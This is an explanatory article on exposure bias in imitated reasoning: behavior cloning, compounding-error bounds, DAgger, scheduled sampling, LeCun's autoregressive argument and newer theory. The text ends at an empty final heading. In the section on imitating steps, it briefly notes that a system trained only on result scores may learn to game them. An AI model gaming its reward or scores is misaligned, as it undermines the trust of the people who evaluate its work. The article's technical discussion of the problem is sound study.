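# Exposure bias in imitated reasoning: when a model's own earlier steps lead it into unfamiliar states

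## What does it mean for an imitator's own reasoning to lead it into unfamiliar states?

Exposure bias is a mismatch between training, when a model continues text that somebody else wrote, and use, when it continues its own. If its own text drifts even slightly from the kind it learned on, the model can end up continuing passages unlike anything in its training, and nothing then guarantees a sensible next line. The problem has long been known in imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by copying demonstrations. It matters for language models that reason in writing because they may write thousands of words of working before they answer, and every word becomes part of the input for the next.

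### How a language model writes, and how it learns from people

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) reduces this to a function that takes a string and returns one symbol. Starting with a question, the function is applied T times, and each symbol it returns is appended to the string before the next application. These T symbols are the chain of thought, and the last one is the answer.

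"Chain of thought" usually means the working that a model writes out between a question and its answer. Tokens are too small a unit for discussing reasoning, so it helps to treat the chain as a sequence of reasoning steps, such as lines of a calculation or sentences of an argument. The number of steps, T, is the horizon. The state is everything the model conditions on when it writes a step, namely the question and all the steps so far.

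The most direct way to make a model reason as people do is to collect chains that people wrote and train the model to predict them. This is behavior cloning. The person is the expert and the model is the imitator (where a stronger model plays the expert, researchers usually speak of a teacher and a student). For a question $x$ and an expert's chain $w_1, \dots, w_T$, training adjusts the imitator to make this sum small:

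$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Each term measures how surprising the expert's next step is to the imitator, given the expert's earlier steps (everything to the right of the bar). The imitator predicts step 6 from the expert's first five steps, even if it would have written a different step 5 itself. Engineers call this teacher forcing. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, call it a "comfort zone" because a bad prediction never affects the next one.

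In use, the imitator has no expert text to condition on, so it predicts step 6 from its own steps 1 to 5. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes this difference between training and use in terms of the states reached. Let $d_{\pi^*}$ be the distribution of states that the expert reaches, $d_{\pi}$ the distribution that the imitator reaches when it runs alone, and $\ell(s, \pi)$ the imitator's error in state $s$. Behavior cloning minimizes the average of $\ell$ over $d_{\pi^*}$, but the user cares about the average over $d_{\pi}$. The two would be the same for a perfect copy, but real imitators are never perfect. Most statistical guarantees assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) had already pointed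 out that this assumption fails for an imitator, because its own choices influence the inputs it meets later.

### A ledger with one wrong subtotal

Suppose an imitator has learned to total ledgers from several thousand sheets that clerks filled in. Each sheet lists amounts with a running subtotal beside each one, and every subtotal is correct. The imitator now gets a new ledger of forty lines. It writes what a clerk would through line 11, where the subtotal is 4,310. Line 12 is 187, so the next subtotal should be 4,497, but the imitator writes 4,479.

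Line 13 is 56. The imitator's state now includes a subtotal, 4,479, that disagrees with the lines above it, something no clerk's sheet contained. The number itself is not the problem. A new ledger nearly always produces subtotals that never occurred in the archive, and the imitator handles them because they agree with the amounts above them.

Several rules fit the clerks' sheets perfectly. One is to add the new amount to the last subtotal, another is to add up all the amounts from the top, and a third is to check the last subtotal first and strike it out if it is wrong. All three give the same figures on correct sheets, so they have the same training loss. They differ at line 13, because the subtotal on line 12 is wrong. The first gives 4,535, the second gives 4,553, and the third goes back to line 12. Which rule the imitator follows, or what mixture of them, depends on accidents of its architecture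 and training. A state is unfamiliar when it is too far from the training data for training to determine what comes next.

A clerk who found 4,479 on a sheet would still respond to it in a definite way. The states now occur with different frequencies, but the right response to each is the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and exposure bias is the case where the imitator's own output causes the shift.

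The harm from an unfamiliar state can be limited. Under the first rule, the final total is 18 short and the error doesn't grow, although every later state still contains the bad figure. So Shen and colleagues overstate the case in their position paper when they write that behavior without support from training data "inevitably degenerates into hallucination". In a mathematical model from *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026), a student learns to improve an estimate step by step. In training it always starts from the teacher's current estimate, but in use it starts from its own and continues for more steps than the teacher ever showed. Depending on how much training data the student had and how many examples each problem supplied, it recovered the teacher's method exactly, made errors that stayed bounded, or made errors that grew without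 limit.

### Wrong steps and unfamiliar states

An unfamiliar state isn't necessarily wrong, and a familiar one can be, though discussions of exposure bias often treat "unfamiliar" and "wrong" as the same.

Real clerks sometimes forget to carry, so suppose the archive had included hundreds of sheets on which a clerk dropped a carry, left the subtotal 100 short and went on down the page. An imitator that drops a carry is then in a state the archive covers well, and its next step will probably be whatever clerks did next. If most clerks failed to notice the error and left it uncorrected, a faithful imitator will leave it uncorrected too. Familiarity makes the imitator's next step predictable from what people did, even if they handled that state badly.

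Suppose that at line 12 the imitator writes "4,500 less 3". The value is right, but no clerk ever wrote a subtotal that way, so line 13 has to start from a kind of expression that isn't in the archive. The imitator might still continue correctly, but its training gives no particular reason to expect that. A supervisor could catch this line only by checking its resemblance to clerks' work, and that check alone would miss the dropped carry.

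Something like the odd but correct step occurs in language models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), a study of students that learn from a stronger model's chains of reasoning, attributes their accumulating errors to the student's "own stylistic deviations" from the teacher. Style and error are hard to separate in real chains, though, because a student that writes differently from its teacher may also reason worse.

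### From driving to text

An early and clear account of the problem comes from driving. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network to steer a converted Chevy van by watching a person drive. The network took in a coarse camera image, 30 pixels by 32, and put out a steering direction. Pomerleau observed in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that because the person steered down the middle of the road, the network would never see how to recover after drifting off center. Good drivers make this problem worse because they supply fewer examples of recovery.

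Pomerleau generated the missing states artificially. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 others, as if the van were up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointed up to six degrees off, and calculated the steering that would bring it back. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could follow the road by itself at up to 20 miles per hour. This method relied on knowing the camera's position, which allowed the correct steering for a displaced van to be calculated geometrically, but no similar formula exists for what a person would think next after an odd paragraph.

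Ross and colleagues later studied the general problem, using a racing video game as one of their tests. They noted that after a single mistake, a learner may face observations completely different from any in the demonstrations. Their remedy, DAgger, has the expert label the states that the learner itself reaches.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) raised the same worry about text in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, which trained networks to caption images, parse sentences and recognize speech. They warned that an early mistake can put a model in "a part of the state space it has never seen". At each word during training, their method randomly feeds the network either the true previous word or its own guess, and it uses the guesses more often as training goes on. On image captions, this raised a standard score for overlap with human captions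 from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding the network its own guesses from the start dropped the score to 11.2, because a network that can't yet write learns little from its own output.

Later that year, in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the problem exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to the data and never to its own predictions. They also found a weakness in the coin-flipping method. Say the reference sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The method still trains the model to produce the fifth word of the reference, so it learns to write "walk" a second time. This happens because the target word continues the reference sentence rather than the one the model has started.

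Text also differs from driving after a recovery. Once the van is back in the middle of the road, its camera image is ordinary again, but a written chain keeps its earlier steps. An imitator that strikes out 4,479 and writes 4,497 has the right subtotal, but its state still contains a struck-out figure, which is familiar only if some clerks left corrections on their sheets. The term "exposure bias" has since spread beyond text. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) applies it to models that do part of their reasoning in hidden vectors, since those models also feed their own output back in.

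### Why imitate steps at all?

No archive of past decisions contains the right decision for a problem that nobody has solved, so a system that imitates decisions has little to imitate. The steps towards an answer may still have precedents, because people have compared quantities, looked for counterexamples and questioned whether sources are reliable many times in writing. If a model could reach a new answer entirely through such steps, its reasoning might still resemble human reasoning even though its conclusion was new.

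*The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organization that worked on machine learning for reasoning, makes a version of this argument. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it followed a well-understood plan and consisted of well-understood modules, so they could trust it without a record of results on very similar tasks. Ought wanted to build AI systems the same way, by dividing long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own and that people can demonstrate. Part of the motive was safety, since a system trained only on the scores of its results may learn to game them. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* similarly supports rewarding a model's individual steps because this encourages the model to follow "a human-approved process".

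Theory also supports showing the steps. Hanneke and colleagues compare learning mathematics from a master's finished proofs alone with also seeing the false starts and abandoned approaches. They prove that the number of examples learners need does not depend on the chain's length when they see whole chains, but can grow in proportion to it when they see only the answers. The result assumes that one fixed rule, from a class of limited complexity, produced every chain, whereas human experts reason less regularly.

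Imitating an expert's reasoning has worked well in experiments where the expert follows a regular procedure. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) trained one imitator to copy only the moves that a search program chose in a maze, and another to copy the search itself, square by square, before moving. On mazes with new layouts, the first failed every time and the second succeeded every time. But the expert's reasoning was extremely regular, since the program searched outward from the start until it met the goal and then traced its way back.

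In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained an agent to move through a simulated grid of rooms, keys and locked doors, writing a short thought at each time step and then acting on it. The agent learned from a million demonstrations by a solver program whose internal plans they translated into English, so the data contained no human thinking. It solved 96.2% of new environments, against 91.2% for an agent that had learned only the actions, and its lead widened as the tasks differed more from those in training.

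An earlier version, which Hu and Clune had trained throughout on the solver's perfect thoughts, often failed in testing. In one run, it formed the mistaken plan of picking up a blue box at step 53 and stuck to it until the run hit its limit at step 2,880. Hu and Clune thought the agent had never learned to drop a wrong thought because it had never practiced having one. Switching abruptly from the solver's thoughts to the agent's own during training produced gibberish such as "pickup door door", but switching gradually worked.

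The thought that trapped the agent, "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission", was an ordinary one for this solver, but the solver's own reasoning contained no example of it persisting through hundreds of fruitless moves. The same could happen to an imitator working on a problem that is new to everyone. Its state always includes the problem and everything it has written about it so far, so that state may be unfamiliar even if each step has many precedents.

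## How fast can small mistakes grow over a chain of steps?

In the simplest model of a chain, every step is right with the same probability p, whatever came before, and a single wrong step ruins the whole chain. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, so a chain of T steps succeeds with probability $p^T$. At p = 0.99, a 10-step chain comes out right about 90% of the time and a 100-step chain about 37%. Setting $p^T$ to one half and taking logarithms gives the length that the imitator completes half the time:

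$$T_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finishing without an error falls to 50% at 69 steps when p = 0.99 and at 693 when p = 0.999. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) drew an optimistic conclusion from this. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.5% would barely show in a test of single steps, yet it doubles the length of task a model can finish.

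Long tasks still need extremely reliable steps. Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, takes 1,023 moves with ten disks and 1,048,575 with twenty. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the twenty-disk version as a test. Under the simple model, a solver must average no more than about one error in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of a perfect run.

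### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this arithmetic to argue against autoregressive language models in March 2023 at the NYU debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* These models continue their own text token by token. All possible token sequences form a branching tree, and the correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. If each new token has probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$.

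LeCun summarized the talk in a thread, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* preserves. In it, he concedes that training can make e smaller but argues that only a non-autoregressive model could remove the problem. A year later, in *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called the flaw "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated this view in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

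*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra and lists its assumptions: e is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) cites a 2024 interview in which LeCun admitted that independence is a strong assumption.

The argument does not require errors to be independent. Let $e_t$ be the probability of leaving the correct tree at token t, given that the answer has stayed inside it so far. The probability of staying inside for all n tokens is then exactly $(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$, however the errors depend on each other. This product goes to zero if $e_t$ always stays above some fixed floor, even a tiny one. If $e_t$ falls fast enough that its sum over all tokens is finite, the product levels off above zero. The argument therefore needs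 $e_t$ to stay above a floor, and whether it does is an empirical question.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, think that tokens don't all share one error rate. They separate a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the many that grammar and the surrounding text nearly determine. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the rest have none, the answer is right about 40% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% if every token had that chance. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9% as answers get longer, accuracy still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Avoiding exponential decay requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize but have not measured.

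Whether an error can be undone depends partly on what counts as a correct answer. If the ledger imitator writes 4,479, strikes it out and writes 4,497, its sheet is no longer flawless but can still end with the right total. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the strict assumption that two sequences never get closer as they grow longer. That assumption suits a comparison of texts position by position, but not a test that grades only the final answer.

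A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* similarly objected that a model can write a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. Another participant replied that the text still drifts away from human writing. If the model differs from people by a steady amount per token, its outputs become exponentially less probable as human text as they get longer, and it must generalize further from its training. The post's author accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion, because a chain can be very improbable as human text and still make sense at every step.

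Miranda suggests fitting a model with two conditions, on track and off track, and some chance of returning. If a reasoner slips on 1% of its on-track steps and recovers on 10% of its off-track steps, the share of steps it spends on track levels off at 91%, however long the chain. Miranda proposes this as an experiment and reports no results.

Meyerson and colleagues posed each move of their puzzle as a separate question and sampled answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. If a single answer is right 99% of the time and the required lead is four votes, their formula gives about one wrong move in 96 million. Their system used an autoregressive model and completed the million-step puzzle without an error. The result is more a counterexample to the claim that such models are "doomed" than a general solution, because voting works only if the right answer is the most common one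 at every step, and the puzzle came with a known plan.

### How one slip can spoil the rest

In the simple model, every step is equally reliable, regardless of the steps before it. Ross and Bagnell asked how large the total damage could be if a mistake can make later steps worse.

Suppose an imitator disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own chains, which is the error that behavior cloning tries to reduce. The imitator now runs alone for T steps, and each bad step costs 1. Until its first mistake, it writes what the expert would have written. It therefore stays in the expert's states, where its risk averages ε per step, and the probability that it slips at all is at most Tε. After a slip it may be somewhere the expert never went, and its error rate there could be anything up to 100%. The slip can cost at most T steps, so the expected damage is at most T ×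 Tε:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here J is the expected total cost of a chain, π is the imitator, and π* is the expert. One factor of T comes from the number of steps where the imitator can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can ruin. Doubling the length of the chain doubles both, so the bound quadruples.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes the case where an imitator has the same risk ε of a first mistake at each step and never recovers from it. In a chain of T steps, the first mistake happens at step t with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and makes T − t + 1 steps bad, counting step t itself. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the expected number of bad steps is about 37.

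Damage reaches the full T²ε when all the mistakes fall on the first step, which could happen if the imitator misreads the question. With 20-step chains and an average error rate of 1% per step, the imitator would then get the first step wrong in 20% of chains. It would lose all 20 steps in each of those chains, for an average loss of 4 steps per chain, which equals T²ε.

### Kääriäinen's example

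The computer scientist Matti Kääriäinen had shown in 2006 that growth of this sort can happen in predicting a sequence. Ross and colleagues quote the result. A predictor has error rate ε when it sees the correct previous output. When it must use its own previous output, the expected number of mistakes over T steps is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The example of tracking a lamp leads to the same formula. Suppose someone flicks the lamp's switch once per step, and the imitator writes "on" or "off" each time by reversing its previous line. At each step, it fails to reverse with probability ε. A slip makes that line and every later line wrong until a second slip cancels it. Line t is therefore wrong when the number of slips so far is odd, which has probability $(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t)/2$. Summing this over T lines gives Kääriäinen's expression.

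At ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes is about 28.7. It would be 1 if somebody corrected each line before the imitator wrote the next. The table gives the expected number for several lengths at the same ε.

| Steps | History always correct | Lamp | No recovery | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 37.2 | 100 |

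In practice an earlier error may only make the next one somewhat more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) approximates this with a coefficient c for how much past errors add to the present risk. If the risk with a clean history is q, the risk at step t is roughly $q(1+c)^{t-1}$. For illustration, with q = 1% and c = 0.05, the risk reaches 11% by step 50, and the expected number of errors by then is about 2, compared with 0.5 if the risk had stayed at 1%. The paper presents the formula as a qualitative approximation and doesn't fit it to data. The formula also breaks down once the predicted risk passes 100%.

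### What it costs to undo a mistake

A lamp-watcher who counted all the flicks from the beginning would put the record right in one line. Ross and colleagues measure this kind of recoverability with a number u. Take any state that the imitator reaches, let it write one wrong step there, and hand the rest of the chain to the expert. The extra cost, compared with letting the expert write that step too, is at most u. Their bound is

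$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where ε is now the error rate on the imitator's own states.

The proof replaces the expert with the imitator one step at a time. In a chain of three steps, the expert first writes all three, then the imitator writes the first, then the first two, then all three. Each version differs from the previous one only in who writes a single step, and the imitator writes every step before it. The change matters only if the expert and the imitator disagree at that step, which happens with probability ε on average, and then it adds at most u. T such changes add at most uTε.

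At ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 1 if u = 1 and 5 if u = 5. If one mistake can ruin the whole chain even when the expert takes every later step, u is about T and the bound is back to 100.

ε is the error rate on the expert's states in one bound and on the imitator's states in the other. Recorded chains are enough to estimate the first, but estimating the second requires an expert to label the imitator's states, as in DAgger. An imitator with a 1% error rate on human chains could have a 40% error rate on its own chains, and its total error would then be high even if u were small.

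In the ledger example, the same damage can count toward either u or ε, depending on whether the clerks check earlier lines. The imitator gets line 12 of 40 wrong and then adds each amount correctly to the bad subtotal, so 29 subtotals are wrong. If the clerks never check earlier lines, a clerk who took over at line 13 would carry on from 4,479 just as the imitator does. The two disagree only on line 12, but that one disagreement leads to 29 wrong subtotals, so u is large. If the clerks always check, a clerk would repair the sheet at once. Each wrong step then adds only one wrong subtotal, so u is small, but the imitator departs from what a clerk would do on all 29 lines. Recoverability therefore depends on the habits of the people imitated as well as on the task.

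Reasoning tasks probably have a small u when errors soon show and are easy to reverse. A programmer who breaks a function can run the tests and restore the old version, and someone solving an equation can check the answer by substituting it back in. In Towers of Hanoi, a legal but mistaken move adds at most two moves to the solution, since the player can put the disk back. If a benchmark accepts only a perfect run, the same move fails the whole task, so u also depends on the scoring.

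A false premise can have a large u if everything later rests on it and nobody has reason to recheck it. In the forum post's chess example, a model commenting on a game writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't, then chooses moves for the wrong position. An expert with the full list of moves could replay them and find the error, but one with only the commentary would start from the same wrong position. The same problem could arise from a subtly false lemma early in a proof, or from a summary that omits a patient's allergy once the original notes are out of view.

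### When the worst case applies

Both bounds are upper limits on the number of mistakes, and T²ε soon stops being informative. Once Tε reaches 1, T²ε is at least T, which is the most mistakes a chain of T steps can contain. An imitator with a 1% error rate reaches this point at 100 steps.

Compounding occurs in practice. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a controller trained by ordinary supervised learning to steer in a racing video game. It predicted the player's steering about as well on new recordings as on the training data, but it failed three or four times per lap when it drove, and more data didn't fix this. Bagnell also suggests reading T as the time over which one mistake can spread, which may be much shorter than the task. If a 1,000-step job consists of 50 separate calculations of 20 steps each, and ε = 0.001, applying the bound to each calculation gives a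 maximum of 20 bad steps in total, compared with 1,000 if the job is treated as one chain.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, distinguish cases by whether the imitator can match the expert and whether the expert visits the states the imitator reaches. If the imitator can match the expert exactly, enough data can drive ε to zero, leaving no errors to compound. They found that several standard benchmarks were of this easy kind and that plain behavior cloning did very well on them. At the other extreme, the imitator can't match the expert and reaches states the expert never visits, and its total error can then actually grow as T²ε. In their example, drivers who are braking usually keep braking a moment later, so a car that imitates them learns to brake whenever it was just braking. If it then brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

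In the intermediate case, the imitator is imperfect but the expert visits all the same states at least occasionally. If the imitator reaches no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε, with ε measured on the expert's states. With C = 20, u = 1, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 20, compared with 100 from T²ε alone. C is hard to estimate for written reasoning. The state includes all the text so far, and hardly any long passage occurs twice, so the comparison only makes sense after grouping similar states, and the bound doesn't provide a way to group them.

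A bound that holds for any imitator with error rate ε may also be too pessimistic about a particular way of training one. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem on which an imitator with error rate ε does as badly as their bound allows. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning would make no mistakes on that problem after seeing one expert chain. They also constructed harder problems, on which the loss grows with the square of the chain's length for every learner, even one that can query the expert during training. In newer analyses of behavior cloning, the loss grows much more slowly under other assumptions about the expert and the cost of errors.

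## Can learning from recorded human reasoning alone avoid that growth?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, behavior cloning can keep an imitator's expected loss from growing with the length of the chain, without anyone correcting the imitator or labeling the states it reaches. Human reasoning meets some of the proof's conditions better than others.

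### From single steps to whole chains

Foster and colleagues start from the probability of a whole chain rather than the error rate on single steps, which the T²ε bound uses. Language models already train on the logarithmic loss, which adds up −log p over the expert's steps. This sum equals −log of the product of the step probabilities, and that product is the probability that the imitator would write the entire chain. Minimizing the sum therefore makes the expert's complete chains as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

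Let P(c) be the probability that the expert writes chain c, and Q(c) the probability that the imitator writes it when it runs alone. The squared Hellinger distance between the two is

$$D^2 = \sum_c \left(\sqrt{P(c)} - \sqrt{Q(c)}\right)^2$$

It is 0 when both write every chain equally often and 2 when they have no chain in common. Suppose training picks the imitator from N candidates, one of which behaves exactly like the expert, on the basis of n recorded chains. With probability at least 1 − δ,

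$$D^2 \le \frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the chain doesn't appear in this bound. If the expert always writes the same step in the same state, the imitator's expected loss is at most 4R times the squared distance, where R is the maximum score for a chain. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded chains and δ = 1%, the squared distance is at most 0.0037. If a chain scores one point for a correct final answer, the imitator's success rate is then at most 1.5 percentage points below the expert's at any chain length.

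The main step of the proof can be illustrated with a clerk and the imitator totaling the same ledger. Their sheets are identical up to the first line where they differ, so the chance that they disagree somewhere on the clerk's sheet equals the chance that they disagree somewhere on the imitator's sheet. Recordings are enough to estimate the first chance, so they also give an estimate of the second.

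The older argument combines two worst cases that don't occur together. An error rate of ε per step could mean that the imitator gets every line wrong on a fraction ε of ledgers, or a single line wrong on a fraction Tε of them. Training on n ledgers can easily miss a type that makes up 1/n of all ledgers, and the imitator may then get all T lines wrong on that type. But training is unlikely to miss a single-line flaw that affects T/n of all ledgers, because about T of the recorded ones would reveal it.

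An imitator that reproduces every recorded step exactly gets a similar guarantee even if it was trained only to minimize the number of wrong steps. Real training rarely fits that well, and with this training objective the remaining error can be multiplied by up to T in use. With the logarithmic loss, stopping slightly short of the best fit adds no factor of T.

### How the loss depends on length

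The table gives the expected loss for different experts and ways of scoring, omitting constants and minor terms. L is ln N when the same rule produces every step. When each step has its own separately learned rule, L₁ is the logarithm of the number of candidates for a single step.

| Scoring | Predictable expert, one rule | Predictable expert, separate rules | Random expert, one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
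| One point per chain | L/n | T·L₁/n | √(L/n) |
| One point per step | T·L/n | T²·L₁/n | T·√(L/n) |

The last column concerns experts who may write different steps in the same state. Suppose a clerk chooses at random between two layouts for each sheet, and one layout scores a point on every line while the other scores none. If the clerk always used the same layout, the imitator could learn it from one sheet, but here it has to estimate how often the clerk chooses the good one. If the true share is about half, an estimate from n sheets is typically off by about 1/(2√n), and the resulting loss on a T-line ledger is T times that error. Keeping the loss to one point takes about T²/4 sheets, which is 25 for ten-line ledgers and 2,500 for hundred-line ledgers.

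Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this quadratic growth in general, even one that can question the expert during training. But when no single step can change the expected total by more than a fixed amount, the number of chains needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to T.

People are random experts in this sense, since two mathematicians rarely write out a proof the same way. If only the final answer counts, R is 1 and the loss is about √(L/n). The imitator needs more chains than it would with a predictable expert, but the number it needs doesn't grow with the length of the chains.

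Foster and colleagues tested the theory with neural networks as the experts. One controlled Walker2d, a simulated stick figure that walks by moving its joints, and another played the Atari game Beamrider. They varied the length of the runs from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the scores so they could be compared across lengths. For a given number of recorded runs, the gap between the imitator's score and the expert's hardly changed with length on Walker2d and shrank slightly on Beamrider, possibly because longer runs contain more data.

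In their text experiment, however, the shortfall grew with length. A small version of the language model GPT-2, the expert, learned to complete strings of brackets by closing them in the right order, and a second network of the same design imitated it. Foster and colleagues explain the growth by arguing that longer strings need a more complex rule, so L itself increases with T. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert's weights, also went up. This evidence is indirect, and the bracket task was the closest of their tasks to written reasoning.

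### Do the conditions hold for human reasoning?

The imitators in these experiments had the same architecture as their experts, so in principle they could match the experts exactly. A model imitating a person may not be able to. People reason partly with diagrams, memories and hunches that they don't write down, so the same text can be followed by different next steps. To match the person, a model trained only on the text would have to get the probabilities of all those steps right.

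N is also enormous for a real language model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the formula becomes informative only after about 11 billion recorded chains. Finer measures of a model's complexity give better numbers, but the theorem is more useful for showing how the loss depends on T than for predicting how large the loss will be.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use the same weights at every step, so they meet the condition of using a single shared rule. The bracket experiment suggests that meeting that condition may not be enough. Every line of a ledger needs the same kind of addition, but the fortieth step of a proof may draw on earlier steps in ways that the fourth does not.

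The guarantee is also an average over problems drawn the same way as the recorded ones. An imitator that fails 1.5% of the time could fail on every problem of one rare type, and the guarantee doesn't cover types missing from the archive.

Recordings can also fall short for a reason unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step problem in which the expert's first step follows a complicated random pattern, but a simple second step can correct for any first step. An imitator that has only recordings must learn the complicated pattern, while one that can ask the expert what to do after its own first step needs to learn only the simple correction.

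### When the model can't match the expert

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied misspecification, where no candidate behaves exactly like the expert. This may arise when a small model learns from a stronger one, or when a model of limited size learns from the whole variety of human text. The loss can then grow with length again, however much data there is.

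Suppose one ledger in a thousand is in old British money, with twelve pence to the shilling, and training can produce only one of two models. Model A totals ordinary ledgers perfectly, but on old-money ledgers it gives each correct subtotal a probability of 1 in 1,000. Model B handles both kinds but gets 0.5% of all lines wrong.

A's average logarithmic loss per line is 0.001 × ln 1,000, or about 0.0069. B's is −ln 0.995, or about 0.0050, so training selects B. Yet A would total 99.9% of ledgers without an error, whatever their length, while B would do so for only 82% of 40-line ledgers and 13% of 400-line ones. More data wouldn't change the choice, because logarithmic loss penalizes A's rare failures so heavily.

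Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. Next-token prediction can settle on a model whose squared distance from the expert is larger than the best candidate's by a factor proportional to T, up to a ceiling. They also prove that every method that adds up a separate loss for each step has a worst case of this kind. They acknowledge that the second proof uses an example in which the best candidate's squared distance is only 2⁻ᵀ, far too small to matter in practice.

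The recorded chains contain enough information to avoid the problem. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator compares candidates on whole chains and limits how much any one chain can count, so it would choose A. But the search it requires is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to the same guarantee, even for a much simplified kind of language model. When the vocabulary has only two symbols, efficient methods can still reduce the factor from T to T/K for any fixed K, though they need more computation as K rises.

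### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' guarantee relies on the imitator matching the expert's steps exactly most of the time. This is possible with words, because a vocabulary is finite. But a steering angle can take any value, so an imitator that turns the wheel by 3.2001 degrees instead of 3.2 hasn't matched the driver.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that error can then grow exponentially with T, even if the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the system is stable (disturbances die away by themselves).

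Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the recordings aren't enough to tell which system the imitator is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but wouldn't imitate the expert. An imitator that copies the expert closely must respond to small deviations in a way that is wrong for one of the systems, and in that system each response makes the next deviation larger. If deviations grow by 10% per step, an error of 0.0001 exceeds 1 after 97 steps. In a simulation of such a system, every imitator that Simchowitz and colleagues trained eventually did worse than both random inputs and no input.

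This is a worst case. The Walker2d imitators also chose continuous actions but showed no such growth. For stable systems, the proof covers imitators whose actions depend smoothly on the current state, with at most a simple kind of randomness. For unstable systems, any method that learns only from the expert's ordinary recordings can fail because of exponential growth.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyzed two remedies. One, for stable systems, is to have the imitator commit to several actions and carry them out without observing the state in between. Disturbances fade while it does so, and the total error stays within a constant factor of the training error. Predicting several actions but carrying out only the first before predicting again doesn't help.

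In an unstable system, the recordings have to change. Researchers add random noise to the expert's movements during some demonstrations but record the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show the imitator how the expert recovers from small deviations, much as shifted camera images did for Pomerleau's network. On a simulated running robot, one round of such recordings worked about as well as methods that consult the expert repeatedly. The equivalent for written reasoning might be to insert wrong lines into people's working and record what they do next.

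Rounding continuous actions to a limited set of values also helps. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves a bound on error for this method that grows with the square of the length instead of exponentially. The proof still requires a form of stability and a smoothness condition on the imitator, and the rounding itself adds some error.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

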